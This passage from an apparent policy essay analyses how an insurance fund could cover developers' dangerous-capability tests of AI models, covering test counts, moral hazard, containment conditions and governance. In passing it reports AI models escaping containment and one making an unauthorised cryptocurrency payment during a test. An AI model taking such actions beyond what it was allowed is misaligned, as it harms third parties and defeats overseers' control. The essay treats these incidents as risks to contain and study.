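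Developers can learn faster if they also count accidents that do little harm. Suppose a developer's 1% estimate combines a 5% chance that the model escapes with a one-in-five chance that an escape causes a large loss. If the developer is as confident in the 5% as it would be after watching 20 tests, then 21 tests without an escape are enough to bring its overall estimate below 0.5%. Incidents elsewhere can help it refine the one-in-five figure. None of the organisations OpenAI warned appears to have made a claim close to $200 million, which suggests that one in five is too high. However, claims can take years, and one incident may have affected several of those organisations.

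### Whose results count, and which tests come first

Pooling results is probably the cheapest way to shorten the fund's life. If five developers run eight tests each a year and learn only from their own, each needs more than 12 years to reach 101 tests. If they share results and the tests are alike, they need two and a half years. If each developer counts a rival's test as half of one of its own, they need about four years.

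The drawback is that one careless developer's large loss would raise the requirement to 301 tests for everyone. The fund should therefore record the cause of each accident, so that other developers can decide whether it could have happened to them. They will also need to know which model the developer tested, which version of the software it used and whether the model had internet access.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes an encouraging precedent from medicine, the Closed Claims Project, which pooled American insurers' records of claims against anaesthetists. What researchers learned from these records led to safer practice and lower premiums. Insurers have often kept data on new risks to themselves, hoping for an advantage over competitors, but a fund can make sharing data a condition of cover.

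With limited money, the fund should start with tests that the board only just refuses. A developer that puts the chance of the large loss at 0.6% may need only 21 tests, while one that puts it at 5% needs 901. Among the narrowly refused tests, the fund should prefer those that several developers can repeat and whose accidents come to light quickly. If each company would run a test only once, and only a lawsuit could reveal its risk, the test would use up money and nobody would learn much from it. It may still be worth running, but a temporary fund is the wrong way to pay for it.

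### When cover ends

Before the first test, the developer should write down its estimate and how confident it is in that estimate. The fund can then work out how many tests it would have to cover. If it would have to cover 1,001 tests, the fund should decline, and the regulator should consider requiring the test instead. If it would have to cover 101, the developer should agree in advance to continue without cover once its estimate reaches the limit. Otherwise the developer could understate its doubts to get into the scheme and raise them again when the cover was about to end.

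In *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, the subsidy shrinks as the bank learns. Cover for a single large loss can't shrink in the same way, because the developer needs at least $90 million of cover until the estimate reaches 0.5% and none after that.

The fund should review the results every year, but count a test as free of large losses only when it is at least six months old and someone has checked its logs. This would have caught one of OpenAI's incidents, in which a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet during a test on 26 June. Forlini reports that OpenAI discovered the payment in September. With the six-month wait, 101 tests take about three years instead of two and a half.

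Cover should also end if the results suggest that the developer's fear was justified. If the true chance of a large loss is 0.2% per test, the probability of two or more in the first 100 tests is only about 1.7%. If the true chance is 1%, that probability is about 26%. After a second large loss, the fund should therefore stop covering that kind of test until developers have found a safer way to run it.

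If neither happens, cover should end after five years. By then the developer will either have learned enough or be unlikely to do so at an acceptable price. Any extension would need a new decision and new funding.

A developer that has given up its cover may need it again. If the 102nd test causes a large loss, the estimate rises from just under 0.5% to about 1% (2 in 202), and the board will refuse the next test. The fund could allow one return to cover if the developer has fixed the cause and the five years are not over.

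### Tests in progress when money runs short

The safest rule would be to set aside $95 million for every test before it starts and hold it until six months after the test ends, in case of late claims. But $400 million would then back only four tests at a time. Even if each test took no time, the fund could cover at most eight a year, or 40 in five years instead of 200.

The fund can cover far more tests if it accepts a small risk of running short. At 40 tests a year, about 20 would be running or within their six months at any time. Even if the developer is right that each test has a 1% chance of a large loss, the chance of three or more large losses among those 20 is about 0.1%. The fund could therefore stop accepting new tests when its balance falls to $200 million, enough for slightly more than two large losses. Under the risks first assumed, it would have about a 7% chance of having to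 stop before the 200th test.

Tests that have already started should keep their cover on the original terms. If the balance falls below what those tests might need, the fund should tell the developers at once so they can stop if they wish. The cover must still apply to anything that happened before a test stopped, because stopping does not undo harm the model has already done. A late claim from a finished test should have the same right to the money as a claim from a later test. Otherwise, a developer would have to worry about accidents in other companies' later tests, and its board could no longer count on the $95 million.

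## Keeping developers careful and the fund independent

A developer has less reason to prevent accidents when a fund pays for them, which economists call moral hazard. Insurers usually respond by making the customer bear more of each loss. But if a testing fund leaves a developer with too much of the potential loss, the developer will go back to refusing the test.

### What cover does to the developer's incentives

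The same invented test has a 2% chance of a $20 million loss and a 0.2% chance of a $200 million loss. Suppose the developer can halve both chances by spending $0.3 million per test on extra containment, such as a second barrier between the model and the internet. The engineers who decide whether to buy it know the true chances. The board cannot check their work, so it continues to fear a 1% chance of the large loss whatever they install.

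What the engineers decide depends on how the developer and the fund share the losses (amounts in millions of dollars):

| Arrangement | Developer pays if the loss is 20 | Developer pays if the loss is 200 | Average saving to the developer from containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | 20 | 200 | 0.400 |
| Fund pays 95 above the first 5 | 5 | 105 | 0.155 |
| The same, but the developer pays 60% of the fund's layer | 14 | 162 | 0.302 |
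| Fund pays only above 110 | 20 | 110 | 0.310 |

Without cover, the developer buys containment because it saves the developer more than it costs. With the fund paying $95 million above the first $5 million, containment saves the developer only $0.155 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. The other $0.245 million of the saving would go to the fund.

Making the developer pay 60% of the fund's layer is just enough to restore its incentive to be careful. But the developer could then lose up to $162 million, more than the $110 million its board will risk, so the board refuses the test.

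A better split is for the fund to pay only the part of a loss above $110 million. The precaution then saves the developer $0.31 million, and the board still allows the test. No other split can raise that saving, because the developer already pays all of a small loss and as much of a large one as its board will accept. But the developer would still turn down a precaution that cost $0.35 million and prevented $0.4 million of harm, so the fund should make containment a condition of cover rather than rely on financial incentives alone.

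The fund and the developer both gain if the fund covers the lower layer and contributes between $0.145 million and $0.245 million towards the containment.

An even cheaper solution may be a report from an engineer whom the board trusts. If the board concluded from it that the containment halved the risk, its estimate of the chance of the large loss would fall from 1% to 0.5%, the most it accepts, and the developer would not need the $95 million of cover. The fund should try this first.

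Containment does not determine how many tests a developer runs. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how often they do it. Under a negligence rule, people who take proper care owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they are careful enough but do the dangerous activity too often.

A fund that requires containment and then pays for the remaining accidents has a similar effect. In the example, each test still costs the fund $0.245 million on average, and the developer can ignore that cost when deciding whether to repeat a test for the tenth time. The fund could keep first runs free and charge for repeats that teach little.

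### Conditions of cover

Shavell also explains why it is harder to enforce conditions than to charge for harm. Under strict liability, a court only has to know how much harm an accident did. Under negligence, it must also decide how much care was appropriate and find out how much care the injurer took. A fund that sets conditions must make the same judgements about care. Its inspector can check that a test network has no outside connection, but not whether the engineer on call will take an alarm seriously. The developer should therefore bear a share of any loss as well as meet the conditions.

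The fund and the developer should agree in writing what the model can reach, who will watch it and which alarms stop the test automatically. The automatic stop matters because OpenAI's staff let an evaluation continue after an alert in June 2026, about two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

An independent inspector should then try to break the containment before the test starts. Anthropic believed its own tests had no internet access, and such a check might have shown otherwise. Allen wants governments to license independent organisations to verify AI systems, and a fund could choose its inspectors from among them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, and want them to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. The inspector's approval should likewise lapse if the developer changes the model, the testing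 software or the network.

The approval should bind the fund for as long as it lasts. If the fund could decide after an accident that the approved containment had been inadequate, the board could not count on the money. The fund should be able to reclaim a payment only if the developer deceived the inspector or changed the set-up after the approval.

A developer might still switch off the extra containment after the inspector leaves, to save the $0.3 million. If the fund recovers everything it paid from any developer it catches, cheating is not worthwhile as long as the fund would catch at least about 30% of cheats after an accident. That detection rate seems achievable if the test's logs go to a computer the developer does not control.

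Prompt reporting lets victims change their passwords before the damage spreads. Charging a developer for each day its report is late is better than cancelling its cover, because the threat of losing cover would give a developer that had missed the deadline a strong reason to hide the accident. American law similarly penalises fuel tank owners $11,000 for each day they fail to report a suspected leak.

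The developer should also state in advance what result would count as bad and how it would respond. If it gets that result and does nothing, the fund should refuse to cover its next test but still pay anyone the first test harmed.

Cover should end when the test ends. The fund would pay the victims if a model stole passwords during a covered run, but not if a customer used the released model to steal passwords a month later. Otherwise a developer could get free insurance for a product by running one cheap test.

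Excluding gross negligence, meaning carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake, is more awkward. Insurers commonly do it, but after a very large accident the victims' lawyers will probably allege it, so the board could lose its cover in the case it fears. A short list of forbidden acts, such as disabling an approved barrier, restarting a test after an automatic stop, or lying to the inspector, would be more predictable. If a developer committed one of these acts, the fund would still pay the victims, then bill the developer.

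### Who applies, and for what

Careless developers have the most to gain from cover, so they may apply first. Suppose one developer is twice as likely to suffer each loss as the developer in the example. Each of its tests would cost the fund $0.98 million on average, compared with $0.49 million for the safer developer. If the fund charged both the average, $0.735 million, the safer developer would pay 50% more than its tests cost the fund. It might stay anyway if it still overestimated its own risk.

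*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) cites a 1995 study of a deposit insurance scheme in Kansas, which found that member banks were more likely to fail than other banks. The study did not establish whether the scheme attracted risky banks or made banks take more risks. A testing fund would face the same uncertainty if covered tests went wrong more often than others. The fund could start to separate the two explanations by collecting each applicant's accident record for the year before it joined. It could also invite all the leading developers to join on the same day, so that careless developers would have less chance to join before the others.

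Selection can also work in a fund's favour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes a study of American drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and became 30% safer once the monitoring started. Similarly, a developer that volunteers to store its logs outside its own control may be showing that it expects the logs to look good.

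Developers may also present commercial work as testing. A developer that sells a security service, in which its model attacks a client's network to find weak points, could call the first few jobs dangerous-capability tests and have the fund pay for any damage. Training is harder to separate from testing, because a developer can use the same run to measure a model and improve it.

The fund should cover only runs that the developer registers beforehand, with a stated question, a fixed number of attempts and a closing date. It should exclude runs done for a customer and runs that update the model during the run. The developer could still use the results to fix the model afterwards.

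### Developers that could not pay for the harm

Some developers would take too little care even without a fund. Shavell's basic model shows why. Let x be what a company spends on care, p(x) the chance of an accident at that level of care, and h the harm the accident does. Society wants the company to keep this total as low as possible:

x + p(x)h

Under strict liability the company pays for all the harm, so it wants the same thing. But if its assets, A, are worth less than the harm, the most it can lose is A. It then minimises x + p(x)A and spends less on care.

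In the testing example, extra containment would save a developer with only $50 million an average of $0.25 million, because bankruptcy would spare it most of the large loss. The developer would therefore not pay $0.3 million for the containment, with or without a fund. Any developer with less than $100 million would make the same choice. Ramakrishnan's developer, which has $5 billion in assets and could cause $200 billion of damage, has the same problem on a larger scale.

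*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* considers which developers could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. Smaller start-ups probably could not. The article leaves open whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, because they would have had to raise the money from investors. Both have grown quickly since then. A $200 million testing accident would therefore bankrupt only small developers, but a catastrophe could bankrupt almost any developer.

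Fines do not solve this, because a bankrupt company cannot pay them either. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that small firms with fuel tanks also ignore rules on risk management, and that compulsory insurance could succeed where fines and rules do not. A testing fund could require a small developer to insure its share of the loss or deposit the money before the test begins.

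A public fund could even make the problem worse. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting a government rescue. If a fund had already paid out $400 million after an accident, the government might find it hard to refuse to cover the victims' remaining losses. Developers would know this, which is another reason to keep them liable for any loss above the fund's limit.

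### Whether insurers make their customers safer

Some of the best evidence comes from petrol stations. In the late 1980s, the US government began requiring owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for a leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds to help them, at a price that did not depend on how likely a station's tanks were to leak. By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its own, so owners had to buy private insurance, which rewarded those with safer tanks.

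Yin, Kunreuther and White found that the share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% afterwards, relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs. The comparison is fairly convincing because nearly every owner used a state fund where one existed, so the careful owners had not already moved to private insurance.

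Insurers had an easy job here, though, because they knew that steel tanks rust and double-walled fibreglass ones rarely do. Nobody can yet tell insurers as reliably what makes a place safe for testing a capable model.

Cyber insurance is a closer comparison. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that such insurance has largely failed to reduce customers' risk. Companies did not have to report most attacks, so insurers had little data. Attackers also changed their methods, and a surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led them to double or triple many premiums.

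Insurers mostly judged a company's security from a questionnaire, which could not show whether the company had set up its protections properly. They set premiums largely by revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security often saved nothing. Insurers that checked more thoroughly risked losing customers to competitors. They also could not learn much from their own claims, because the lawyers they supplied after an attack sometimes kept details of the victim's safeguards out of the record.

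There are signs of the same weakness in AI. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. But in another survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing autonomous AI agents.

Other writers are more hopeful. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* argues that if insurers find AI too risky to cover, the industry will have a clear reason to develop better safety standards. Cyber insurers have also demanded some specific precautions, such as a second proof of identity at login. A testing fund has an advantage over these insurers because it can insist on full logs and has no competitors offering easier terms.

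*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reviews many industries and finds that results depend on the kind of insurer. Its author works for an AI insurance company, but the article reports failures as well as successes. Most of the best-known successes involve mutuals, though specialist insurers can also do well. For example, the specialist insurer that covers American nuclear plants employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts its premiums based on what it finds.

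According to the article, national compensation funds such as the one for American oil spills are likely to have the worst results, and are reasonable only alongside strict regulation. The American fund's main income is a fixed tax per barrel, so a careful oil company pays the same rate as a careless one. A testing fund with no conditions would have the same defect.

Weil and Arnold point out that insurance without liability probably will not make companies bear the costs they impose on others. This is another reason for a fund to pay victims without releasing the developer from its own share.

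Insurance tends to discourage customers from investigating their own risk, and accurate pricing can add to this. Suppose a developer's containment is equally likely to be sound or leaky. The fund charges $0.245 million per test if an inspector finds it sound, $0.735 million if the inspector finds it leaky, and the average, $0.49 million, if nobody has looked. An inspection doesn't change the average fee, but it replaces a known fee with a gamble, which Bajtelsmit and Thistle call "classification risk". The developer may avoid an inspection unless it could save enough by fixing a leak to justify the gamble.

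In earlier papers, Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that information about accident risk could have negative value for a customer if the insurer could see whether the customer had investigated, but not if it couldn't. A fund that checks whether developers have carried out inspections, but doesn't require them, might therefore discourage them. The fund should require an inspection from every applicant and charge nothing extra for faults that the developer repairs.

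### Who pays and who decides

A fund also has to resist capture, which happens when a public scheme starts to serve the companies it deals with. The 200 tests in the example cost the fund an average total of $98 million. That is about 30 cents per American, but nearly $20 million for each of five developers. The developers therefore have far more reason than taxpayers to follow the fund's decisions closely.

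The source of the money affects who has influence:

| | Public money | Industry levy | Mutual insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers | Developers, at a rate set by law | Members, through premiums and payments after a large loss |
| Who would normally choose the tests | Officials | A board, probably with industry members | The members' engineers |
| Who would normally decide claims | Officials | The fund's managers | Managers who answer to the members |
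| Main weakness | Developers press for easy terms at no cost to themselves | Careful developers pay for careless ones | Members may avoid tests that would embarrass them all |

The members of a mutual are probably the best judges of containment. If five members share claims equally, a $95 million claim by one costs each of the others $19 million, so they have good reason to inspect one another's work. They also understand the technology better than most officials do. But they share an interest in not finding a capability that might lead to stricter regulation, so they should not decide which dangers to test for.

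Officials have less reason than developers to avoid a bad result, but they may need developers' help to understand an application. Funding the scheme through a levy on developers would spare taxpayers the cost, but it would still leave open who decides on applications. If the levy were based only on revenue, the largest companies would pay the most, but developers would not pay less for being careful. The rate should therefore also depend on each developer's record of accidents and breaches of the fund's conditions.

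Beneficiaries can gain a formal role, as fuel tank owners did in Michigan. A 2012 state law set up an advisory board on cleaning up leaks from underground storage tanks (USTs). Its members were to include tank owners and operators as well as experts in dealing with leaks, according to the report of the Michigan UST System Cleanup Advisory Board. By 2018, Michigan again had a cleanup fund, which received $20 million a year from a fee of one cent per gallon on petroleum products, according to slides by Reisner (2018), the head of the state's tank authority. The owners on the board stood to gain from the fund, but this evidence does not prove that they brought it back.

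The decisions should be split among separate parties. Developers would pay through a mutual, backed by public money for the largest losses, and the mutual's engineers would inspect containment. A public testing institute would choose the tests. Someone with no role in either organisation would decide claims, so that nobody who approved a test would also judge whether it had gone wrong.

### Evaluators and employees under pressure

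The fund needs honest reports from outside evaluators, who depend on developers' goodwill for access. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can strongly influence what an assessment covers and whether anyone publishes it, and that deeper access usually comes through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

If the developer chose the fund's inspector, it could look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms that stop companies from shopping around, and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company they examine. A fund could collect a fee from every developer and assign inspectors itself, so that an inspector who failed a set-up would be no less likely to get the next job.

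Employees are in a weaker position than outside evaluators. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

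Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was his job. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers say that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. The researchers also write that they fear the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

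Outsiders cannot tell from this which account is right. OpenAI has secrets worth protecting, and METR could not have investigated properly without speaking to staff. Whatever happened, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

A contract for cover could reduce the uncertainty by listing what staff may tell the inspector, naming someone outside the company to settle doubtful cases within a day, and forbidding the developer from punishing anyone for sharing listed information. It would not protect employees who shared other secrets.

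### Whether cover favours large companies

Fixed costs favour developers that test a lot. If inspecting a test set-up costs $1 million, a company that runs 40 tests on it pays $25,000 per test, while one that runs two pays $500,000. The developer's $5 million share of a loss is trivial for Google but could put a start-up out of business. If the fund accepts applications in the order they arrive, companies with large legal departments will probably get most of the money.

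The largest companies have the weakest claim to the subsidy. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to lose $200 million. If its board has a rule against risking more than $110 million, the board could change that rule. Before offering public money, the fund should ask why the board has not done so.

The fund could limit any one developer to a quarter of the covered tests and let small developers use set-ups that an inspector has already approved for others. Reducing a small developer's share of the loss is riskier, because a company that might go bankrupt already has too little reason to be careful. Letting small developers pay their deposits in instalments before the test would be safer.

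A mutual would have a different problem if its largest members could leave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* warns that big companies often satisfy insurance requirements through a captive, an insurer that they own and that covers only them. A captive is unlikely to challenge its owner, and if large developers used captives, smaller ones might find no affordable insurance. For the mutual to work, the law should not let developers use a captive instead of joining.

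### Safeguards and signs of failure

Fixed rules for claims, such as a rule that the fund pays repair costs and proven losses from a registered run, leave its managers little room to favour a friend. But a developer might agree to an inflated claim from a business partner, knowing that the fund would pay most of it. The fund should therefore appoint someone to check every large settlement.

For each payment, the fund should publish the developer's name, the cause of the accident and the amount. It can do this without revealing what the test found about the model. Other developers could then complain if the fund made a payment that broke its own conditions.

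Strict conflict-of-interest rules would be harder to apply because the field is so small. Even *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, which recommends how insurers should assess AI companies, has authors from Anthropic and OpenAI. A fund that rejected everyone with a past connection to a developer might find nobody who understood the tests. The fund could instead accept former employees after a waiting period but exclude anyone who still held shares in a developer.

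An outside auditor should examine a sample of approvals and claims each year. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI that could withdraw accreditation, modelled on the US board that oversees company auditors. Such a body could appoint the fund's auditor, so the fund's managers would not choose their own.

An automatic end date means that someone must defend the fund in public before it can continue. The fund could still continue long past that date, as the nuclear scheme has continued long past its original ten years. The law should therefore require outside experts to estimate, before any extension, how many tests developers would have refused without the fund.

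Several warning signs could show that the fund was failing before that date, though most have a possible innocent explanation:

| Warning sign | What may have gone wrong | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Developers had scheduled or budgeted for covered tests before they applied | The fund is paying for tests that would have happened anyway | They had planned the tests but were waiting for board approval |
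| Bad results never change a release | Developers test only for show | They had already added safeguards as a precaution |
| Inspectors approve every set-up at the first attempt | Inspectors are too lenient | Developers are copying designs that have already passed |
| One developer receives most of the cover | The rules favour large companies | The others have no suitable tests yet |
| Small accidents are more common than expected | Developers have become careless | Reporting has improved |

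For the last sign, four small losses in the first 100 tests should prompt new inspections. If the extra containment works, the chance of a small loss falls to 1% per test, and the chance of four or more in 100 tests is only about 2%, compared with about 14% without the containment.

Tests that would have happened anyway are harder to spot, because developers know which answer favours their application. To help identify them, the fund could hold a lottery among applications that seem borderline, covering half at once and making the rest wait three months. It could then count how many of the waiting developers run the test without cover. If most do, the fund is probably paying for tests that developers would have run anyway. The lottery would delay some useful tests, so the fund should leave out any that must finish before a release.
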